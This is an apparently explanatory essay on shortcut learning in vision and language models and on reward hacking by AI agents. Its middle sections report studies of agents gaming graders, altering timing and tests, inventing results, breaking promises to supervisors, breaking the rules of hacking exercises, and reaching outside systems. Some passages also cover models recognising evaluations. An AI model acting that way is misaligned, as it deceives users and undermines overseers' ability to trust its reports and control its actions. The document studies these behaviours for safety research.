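Every photograph carries faint traces of the lens and sensor that captured it, and of any JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in the output of 47 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A simple linear classifier trained on the numbers from CLIP-type encoders could identify which of six compression levels an image had with more than 80% accuracy.

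To test the effect of camera type, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when the incorrect candidates came from the same type of camera as the correct match. When the incorrect candidates came from the same type of camera as the query, those encoders' accuracy fell below 85%, because they sometimes ranked a photograph of a different subject above the correct match.

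In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues tested where this sensitivity comes from. They suspected that camera and compression settings correlate with subject matter in the training data. For instance, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings, then recompressed the images, varying the share that used their class's setting.

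When compression settings were unrelated to image class, a ResNet-50's output predicted the setting barely better than chance. As the link between setting and class grew stronger, the output predicted the setting more accurately, and compression interfered more with object recognition. Strong links lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images recompressed in the same way as the training images, as expected of a model that learns the statistical patterns in its training data. The model also became more sensitive to resizing and camera maker, although only compression had been linked to the classes. In another experiment with captioned LAION images, strengthening the natural link between subject and camera settings also increased the interference.

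For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet, the effect was modest. Stojnić and colleagues classified each test image by its most similar training images. In one condition, training images of the correct class had been processed the same way as the test image, and in the other, images of the wrong classes had. Accuracy differed between the conditions by 2.7 points for compression and 4.2 for resizing. In the camera task, the gap between the two kinds of candidate was 3.5 points. These conditions were deliberately extreme, and when Ramos and colleagues assigned processing at random, accuracy fell only slightly. CLIP-type encoders were the most sensitive, and encoders that learned without labels or captions were generally the least.

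Training on the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 21,000 classes instead of the usual 1,000, seems to have strengthened one kind of unintended pattern and reduced another. Compression is more strongly linked to class in the larger version, and encoders trained on it were more sensitive to compression traces. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that training first on the larger version made networks less likely to be misled by visible features that accompany an object, though later training on the smaller version undid part of the gain.

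### Word overlap in language models

The best-known test for shortcuts in language models concerns entailment, or whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, trained on a standard collection of sentence pairs, gets about 84% of new pairs right. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that such models answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. They built a test called HANS in which this rule often fails. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". BERT did very badly on such pairs.

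The failure varied between copies of the same model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in random factors. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. The training data only partly determined which rule each copy learned.

Larger models with more pretraining did better on HANS. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) traced the improvement to pretrained models' ability to generalise from a small number of training pairs that contradict the overlap rule. When such pairs were very scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

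Modern language models can answer such questions from instructions alone, without training on a collection of pairs. Li and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these models still exploit shortcuts, citing a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues. In that study, larger models were more likely to use shortcuts when they answered directly, with or without a few worked examples, and reasoning step by step reduced the problem. The models tested are now several generations old, and developers have since trained models to reason at length, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

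A good score on a shifted test would not show that a model has stopped relying on unintended patterns either. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, question the common assumption that such tests capture the failures that matter in use. Two collections of questions can contain the same shortcut, as can X-rays from two hospitals.

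### Which patterns go and which stay

Scale seems to work best against patterns that a more varied dataset often contradicts. For example, drawings and unusual photographs show objects without their normal texture, and ordinary text contains many sentences whose meaning depends on word order. A larger network also makes better use of the intended cue, so the shortcut improves its predictions less.

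Patterns that hold across the whole collection are harder to remove. However many photographs one gathers, polar bears will usually be standing on snow, and professional sports photographs will usually have been taken with long lenses. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that, after allowing for overall accuracy, CLIP models handled unusual shapes, textures and colours better than other ImageNet models did, but handled unusual backgrounds only about as well. In *OODBench* (2026), all ten leading vision-language models still did significantly worse on a hard set of unfamiliar street scenes than on ordinary ones, though that alone does not show which patterns misled them.

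New abilities can also bring new errors. A network that has learned from captions can recognise written words, so writing in a photograph can mislead it about the object. It may also confuse two meanings of a word, such as crane the bird and crane the machine. *From What to How* (2025) found that misleading visual features affected CLIP less than simple classifiers trained for the task, but that CLIP did significantly worse with ambiguous words and writing in images. Larger CLIP models did better overall, so scale reduced some of the errors that learning from captions had introduced.

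## Do present AI agents misread the task or disregard it?

The boat-racing agent had no concept of a race and could not represent what OpenAI's researchers hoped to see, so it makes little sense to ask whether it misunderstood or ignored their wishes. But developers train language models on a vast amount of text about software tests, cheating and what people usually mean by a request, so an agent built on one can often state what the user wants.

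An agent misreads a task if its account of what the user wants is wrong, and disregards the task if its account is right but it acts against what the user wants. Either failure may involve a pattern the designers did not anticipate, such as a gap in the scoring code. When an agent disregards the task, though, the gap does not explain why the agent cheated, although it explains how it could.

### What agents answer when asked

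METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported clear early cases in OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Its program returned the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, and it also interfered with the timing. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploit was what the user intended.

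The ten answers all concern one plan, and o3 gave them after making it, in reply to a question that hints at a problem. They show that o3 could recognise the exploit as unwanted, but not that it had done so while planning. OpenAI also ran a METR classifier over o3's private reasoning on 2,752 earlier requests. In the flagged cases that METR read, the reasoning described much the same exploits as the visible answers, so o3 had not used them by accident.

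METR found the behaviour in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, where o3 could usually see the whole scoring function, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated in every run. People who did the same tasks for METR earned more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. A few used cruder methods, such as starting the clock late.

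The evidence from later models is more mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden string in a simulated computer system while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that when asked about an attempt to break those limits, models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but described it as allowed. AISI thinks this may be a misunderstanding, but it could also be a false excuse, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took it.

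### Telling agents not to cheat

If agents cheat because the instructions leave room for it, clearer instructions should stop them. METR added different instructions to one of its tasks, ran o3 twenty times with each, and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to cheat.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts: a plain one, one asking for a legitimate solution without searching the internet, and one listing forbidden actions and threatening automatic failure. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits, such as a hidden file containing the solution, in text games like Wordle so that a program could detect with certainty when a model used one. They tested five models with the rules alone, with an instruction to follow the rules, and with an explicit ban on hacking.

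| Test | Instruction | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 | Solve the task in the intended way | Almost no change, still in most runs |
| METR, o3 | Do not cheat | Almost no change, still in most runs |
| METR, o3 | Do not reward hack | Almost no change, still in most runs |
| METR, o3 | The work helps scientists and has real consequences | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Kouremetis, 22 models | List of banned actions, threat of failure | Fell from 33.0% to 8.5% |
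| Roth and colleagues, 5 models | Hacking is forbidden | Fell in all five models, but not to zero |

With 20 runs, 14 cheating attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 46% to 88%. METR could therefore have missed a moderate effect of any one wording, but would probably have noticed one that made cheating rare. METR acknowledges that o3 may have recognised the research scenario as contrived.

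The later studies found that explicit rules reduced cheating considerably, so much of it depended on what the prompt seemed to permit. Unclear wording is less likely to explain the rest, because the agents had just been given a list of banned actions. Kouremetis found that eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest prompt, and that cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Four models cheated more when told not to, but some of those increases may be chance, because each model did each exercise only once per prompt and one extra case raises its rate by more than four points.

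Pressure to win had little effect on cheating in the text games. Claude and Gemini models even cheated less when told in the prompt that they would be replaced if they lost, and Roth and colleagues cannot explain why.

### Agents that misunderstand the task

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small maze-like safety tests into text. Each test has a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The prompt gave a model the map, its position and the possible moves, but not the goal.

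On one map, the agent is supposed to circle a track marked with arrows. GPT-5-mini instead stepped on and off a single arrow, and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit. But GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 points of visible reward, while a Qwen model that completed laps averaged 24.07. An agent maximising visible reward would have circled the track, so GPT-5-mini looks more like it was stuck than gaming the reward. A test about watering tomatoes is better evidence of gaming, since GPT-5-mini's visible reward there was 13.26 and its hidden score was 3.41.

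Another result looked safe but came from a mistake. One map contains a tile, marked with the letter I, that can shut the agent down, and the hidden score rewards agents that do not avoid it. The same Qwen model scored 41.27, near the maximum, because it mistook the I for an object to collect and moved straight onto it. After the shutdown, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

Telling agents the goal only partly helped. A second Qwen model, trained without extended reasoning, had a hidden score of −9.06 on the track. Its score rose to 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps. That was still less than half of the 48.42 that the first Qwen model reached without being told. Some of these failures therefore come from a lack of ability, and neither "misread" nor "disregarded" describes them well.

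Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the maps with reinforcement learning. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were already competent enough to find a locally rewarding strategy, and they settled on it before finding a safer one.

### What reinforcement learning changes

A model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests. If it cheats there, it must have acquired the tendency earlier, probably during reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks.

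*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs, that could always be solved honestly. The shortcuts included reading files meant for the grader and inventing the results of skipped steps. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and the same initial training on text. Their developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%, and R1-Zero's was higher in all four kinds of task. This is good evidence that the later stages of training affect the exploit rate, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning itself raises it. The example answers may have taught V3 to follow users' requests, and R1-Zero never had that training.

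The smallest rates also look too low for the sample size. Each model did ten instances of each kind of task, with six steps in each, so a single exploit should give a rate well over 1%. Yet V3's published rates for the four kinds are between 0.4% and 0.8%. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between the sibling models.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports a smaller effect in a broader comparison of eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, an agent has to summarise a set of articles, but one file is empty and the scoring code checks only the format of the answers. The agent games this test if it invents a summary for the empty file. In another, a customer-service agent must send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measured whether it left out the link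 more often with angry customers.

The later model gamed its tasks more often in all four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The relative increases ranged from 32% to 170%, with a 56% increase from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, which is a different model from R1-Zero. Some of these increases may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models had more trouble getting far enough in the complicated settings to cheat.

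Exploit rates rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The developers had trained all these models on mathematics and coding problems, so the tendency was strongest on tasks like those in training but also appeared on other tasks.

### Setting the grader against the user

Reinforcement learning could teach a model particular tricks, or it could teach the model to work out what its grader will reward and do that, whatever the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second possibility reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeker acts exactly like a model that does what its developers want, just as "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same behaviour during training in CoinRun.

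To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believes about its grader:

1. They used a language model to write thousands of articles, memos and papers about a fictional world. In this world, the grader prefers one style of code, while users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
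3. They gave both copies coding tasks that did not mention the preferences and counted how often each style appeared.

Let R be the share of answers that use style f. The result is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The styles are trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither is better for the user.

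Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer that looks best. Training models on documents about only the grader's preferences did not work either, because the models inferred that everyone else shared those preferences. For example, after training on documents in which European law required a certain style, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership must endorse European law.

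Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. The method correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership on all four sets of tasks. The model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four, possibly because it had learned its role less well. The method may therefore overstate how much some models favour the grader, but this matters less when it is used to compare two stages of the same model.

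They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of an o3 training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint favoured the grader more than the early one did. The model's preferences among users, the leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to all authority.

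The most important experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and the leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

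| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The documents saying that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed little, while the opposite set nearly ended the behaviour, even though it also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. We would expect this if the model already assumed its grader wanted finished tasks. Both sets lowered the early checkpoint's rate, so Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general.

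In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that an honest refusal would fail the grader's tests, and then made the promise and broke it. This is plainly not a case of misreading, but the researchers chose the transcript for its clarity, so it does not show how common such reasoning is.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to alter the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for Redwood's version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned altering tests, and a narrow habit of altering them should not make a model more responsive to the kind of loop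 a grader prefers.

All the evidence on o3 comes from a single training run, on mostly short programming tasks. The checkpoints also differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. Safety training could reduce reward-seeking, or it could teach a reward-seeker that graders reward honesty.

### Current rates and why they differ

AISI found attempts to cheat in every model it checked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that there were five models. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives rates of 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

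The AI safety company Gray Swan published a wider range in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Test | Models | Range | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
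| Thaman | 13 | 0% to 13.9% | Steps, or chains of steps, with an exploit |
| Roth and colleagues | 12 | 8.5% to 28.5% | Series of three games with at least one planted exploit |
| AISI | 5 | 7.8% to 14.1% | Hacking exercises with an attempt to cheat |
| Gray Swan | 20 | 0.8% to 62.8% | Runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios |

One cannot rank models across these tests, even where the percentages look similar. If a model has a 10% chance of cheating in each game, independent of the others, it will cheat at least once in about 27% of three-game series. AISI includes failed attempts in its rates, which it calls lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

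The tests also define cheating differently. AISI counts any action outside the rules of a hacking exercise. Gray Swan includes damage an agent does while pursuing a goal. In Faisal's example, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. That could be carelessness, and it seems to have little in common with rewriting its own score.

Even a single set of runs can yield several cheating rates. Kouremetis reports a cheating propensity of 33.0% under the plain prompt and cheating in 37.1% of passes. Since models passed 41.5% of the time, passes that involved cheating made up 15.4% of all runs. Earlier audits of the hacking benchmark Cybench found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs.

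It is safer to compare scores from the same test. On Gray Swan's test, the newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. An average can still hide a weakness, since an agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

### Capability and cheating

More capable models might cheat less because they can do the work, or cheat more because they can find more loopholes. AISI found no clear trend and attributed the differences between models largely to how developers train them. Thaman's results are similar. OpenAI's o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o (87.9% against 79.5%) and cheated far more (11.8% against 0.9%), but Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate and used no exploits.

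Roth and colleagues measured how often each model won games without cheating, which is a cleaner measure of ability than a raw score. Across their 12 models, the correlation between this win rate and the rate of cheating is about 0.33, and it falls to about 0.08 when the weakest model is left out.

The difficulty of the task has a more consistent effect. Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more as the games got harder. Thaman made the honest route longer without adding exploits, and the rate of cheating rose in all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, though the smallest increases could be due to chance. In an extreme case, AISI had accidentally made an exercise impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security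 alert.

This may explain why the evidence on how capability affects cheating is mixed. A given task is easier for a more capable model, so the model should cheat less on an old test. But people also give it harder tasks, and on those it may cheat as much as its predecessors did.

Longer reasoning makes little difference. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they compared cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning.

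Cheating also distorts measurements of capability. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take humans. It normally counts cheating as failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model, and its estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. In a chart of cheating against test scores, the scores therefore partly reflect cheating too.

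### Habit, approval or unclear instructions

Unclear instructions explain some of this behaviour. Explicit bans reduce cheating, and agents often describe an exploit as ordinary efficiency. Among the exploits where Thaman could see the model's reasoning, 72% included an explicit justification. One model reasoned that checking a folder of index files beside the logs would be quicker than checking the logs. Nothing in the task forbade this, and a person might have done the same. But another model invented plausible results because the checker examined only their format, and no sensible reading of the request allows that.

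User complaints also suggest that cheating for a score is only a small part of what goes wrong. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports about AI agents. An automatic classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and users may not notice a well-hidden exploit.

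Learned habit best explains cheating that gains nothing. On one METR task, agents often assumed that the test contained the answers and wrote code to read them, although it contained none. Habit would also explain why exploits are concentrated in coding, where models have had the most practice. Roth and colleagues found that a model that had cheated in one game almost always cheated again. This is weaker evidence for habit, because the model remembered the earlier games and anything trying to win would repeat a method that had worked.

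A fixed habit cannot explain the broken promises, because both copies of the late checkpoint had the same task and differed only in their beliefs about the grader and the leadership. Pursuit of the grader's approval explains that result better than the alternatives do, and research on the internals of other models offers some support. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

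The explanations also overlap. A model that has learned to look for the grader's files on every coding task has a habit, and that habit helps it win the grader's approval. Nobody has published a test that could measure how much each explanation contributes in released models.

So some agents misread the task, while others represent it correctly but disregard it. Even when an agent disregards the task, an unanticipated pattern may be part of the cause. In training, reward always came from the grader, whose scores usually matched what developers wanted. A model could learn to follow either the grader or the developers' wishes, much as the fourth view's reward models learned to follow length. The goblin case shows that developers may not notice when the grader rewards something they don't want.

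A model that has learned to follow the grader may pass a test for cheating because it recognises the test and works out that honesty will score best. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside evidence that the model can tell when it is being evaluated. The same caution applies to the 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which could come from a model that does what users want or from one that has learned what such tests reward.

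## Can unintended patterns be foreseen or detected?

Designers may fail to anticipate a pattern because nobody looked for it or because nobody could have known about it. Anyone who looked through a few CoinRun training levels could have seen that the coin was always at the right-hand end. But no eye specialist could have said which features of a retinal photograph reveal a patient's sex, and researchers still can't explain most of the accuracy of neural networks that predict sex from these photographs.

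Before training, developers can work out from the data and the objective which mistakes to expect. After training, they can search the network for patterns it should not be using.

### Predicting mistakes from the objective

Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of text from the internet. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked what mistakes this objective should produce, then tested for them. Their main example is a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each coded message has one correct solution, so a model should decode odd sentences as accurately as ordinary ones.

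It matters to a system that estimates probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text. A perfect decoder would set it to zero for every message but the right one, so the second factor would make no difference. A network's estimates are imperfect, so several candidates remain possible and the more ordinary ones have an advantage. In one test, the correct solution was that some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 answered that they "were changed". To illustrate with invented numbers, "chanted" might fit the coded letters 50 times as well as "changed", while "changed" is 200 times as likely in ordinary English. Combining the two factors makes "changed" 4 times as likely as "chanted".

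McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer was a likely sentence, and better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The most common shifts online are 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (which people use to hide spoilers). GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages correctly with each of these shifts, and less than 3% with any other.

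They expected the probability of the input to matter less often, mainly when a model has to remember something about that particular input. This prediction was also correct. Input probability made little difference on most tasks but a large one when models had to give a public figure's date of birth. A theory that also predicts where an effect should be weak is easier to refute, so this result is stronger evidence than another list of failures would be.

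The method has limits as a forecast. GPT-4 was already in use, so the researchers predicted the results of their tests, not the behaviour of a future model. They also chose tasks on which they expected models to struggle, and they claim only that some cases are harder for models, not impossible. Their argument lets them predict the direction of an effect but not its size. Claude 3, for example, decoded several rare shifts well.

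*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a fairer test, using OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The model did much better than its predecessors on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely solutions to 92% for the most likely. Even when it was about as accurate on the rare version of a task as on the common one, it sometimes used more reasoning tokens (the units of text a model produces). For example, it formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task.

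The researchers tested a version from September 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models fail. They suggest that running code might remove the effect, since a program's output does not depend on how likely that output is.

This kind of failure fits the first view, because "changed" is the better guess based on English usage, and the model's answer reflects the text it learned from.

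### Sudden abilities

A language model's average loss can be a poor guide to what a larger model will be able to do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out that this loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare particular abilities to a single day's weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

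In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, and scores a point only if all L digits are right. Then

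accuracy ≈ p^L

If p, the chance of getting each digit right, rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, accuracy on five-digit answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. By the same formula, GPT-3's accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit if every answer had three digits. That rise is much less sudden, though still large between the last two models, which differ in size by a factor of 13.

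When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, scores improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. With more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got a few right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for close answers.

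*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that some smooth measures can improve without the model getting better at the task. One of them, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that has learned nothing about the questions scores 1.5 on average if it always puts all its confidence in option A, but 0.75 if it gives every option 25%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that some jumps in performance, such as those in modular arithmetic, remain whichever measure one uses.

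Chance also affects whether a capability seems to appear suddenly as models grow. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the models fell into a group that did well and a group that did badly, depending on the random seed. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise in performance.

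If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a task, someone who had measured p in small models could have predicted the jump. But that person would have had to choose the task first, and Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of ability can stay unknown until somebody types the right input. The same problem makes unwanted behaviour harder to predict. For example, nothing in the behaviour of Pan and colleagues' smaller networks indicated that a larger one would park the car on the slip road.

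### Sorting explanations into groups

If nobody predicted a pattern, someone may still find it in the trained network. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used relevance maps, a kind of saliency map. Their method starts with the score for the answer and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

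R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Here R is a unit's relevance and z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes back 6 to the first and 2 to the second. At the end, the pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

One such map explains one answer, and nobody can study thousands of them closely. The researchers therefore had a program sort them:

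1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common small size.
3. Group maps that resemble each other, using spectral clustering, a standard technique based on the eigenvalues of a table of similarities.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates that the groups are clearly separate, and show those groups to a person.

The horse images in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs, fell into four groups according to what a classifier trained on the set had relied on. In one group it had relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, it had relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for almost a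 decade without noticing.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then confirmed that the classifier used the tag. Cutting it out of horse pictures greatly weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

The horse classifier was an older kind of model, although people often tell this story about deep learning. It was based on Fisher vectors, which summarise an image's local features statistically. A deep network trained on the same pictures relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected it. However, it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes. The software padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding this added to pictures of sky. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye, but the grouping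 revealed it. This is better evidence for the method than the horse example, because individual maps had already exposed the tag.

A person still has to notice that a group looks wrong. The method should also work best for patterns that appear in a definite place in the picture, like a tag or a border, so the network that recognised hospitals from almost any part of an X-ray might not have produced an unusual group.

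### When nobody suspects the pattern

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that difficulty in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in training images so they knew what each network had learned. In one case, they put a hospital's tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays made it classify them as "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as normal if no planted pattern had this effect more than 10% of the time.

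They compared the networks' explanation maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On tagged X-rays, the faulty network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so someone who suspected that the network relied on the tag could have confirmed it. But maps from normal networks also highlighted the tag, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61. In a task on dog breeds, a user could not have told from the simplest kind of map which network relied on the tag, because the map scored 0.71 for the network that did and 0.76 for the one that did not.

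The researchers also compared maps from faulty and normal networks on images without the tag, which may be the only images an engineer has before deployment. They conclude that the maps gave no warning, but their figures are less clear. On the X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. However, an engineer would have no normal network to compare with, and a difference between two maps does not show what is wrong.

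Their study of 200 people is more convincing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The table gives the median ratings for the faulty classifier.

| Explanation shown | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Map of important pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
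| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people slightly more doubtful, but only those who had received a warning and could test named concepts rejected the classifier. That method requires someone to name the tag as a concept. None of the methods worked reliably on a blurred background, even for people who knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, suggests that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts.

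### Automated search

Newer methods try to propose suspect patterns as well as test them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives a language model training texts without their labels and asks it for surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. It keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then has a language model rewrite texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes.

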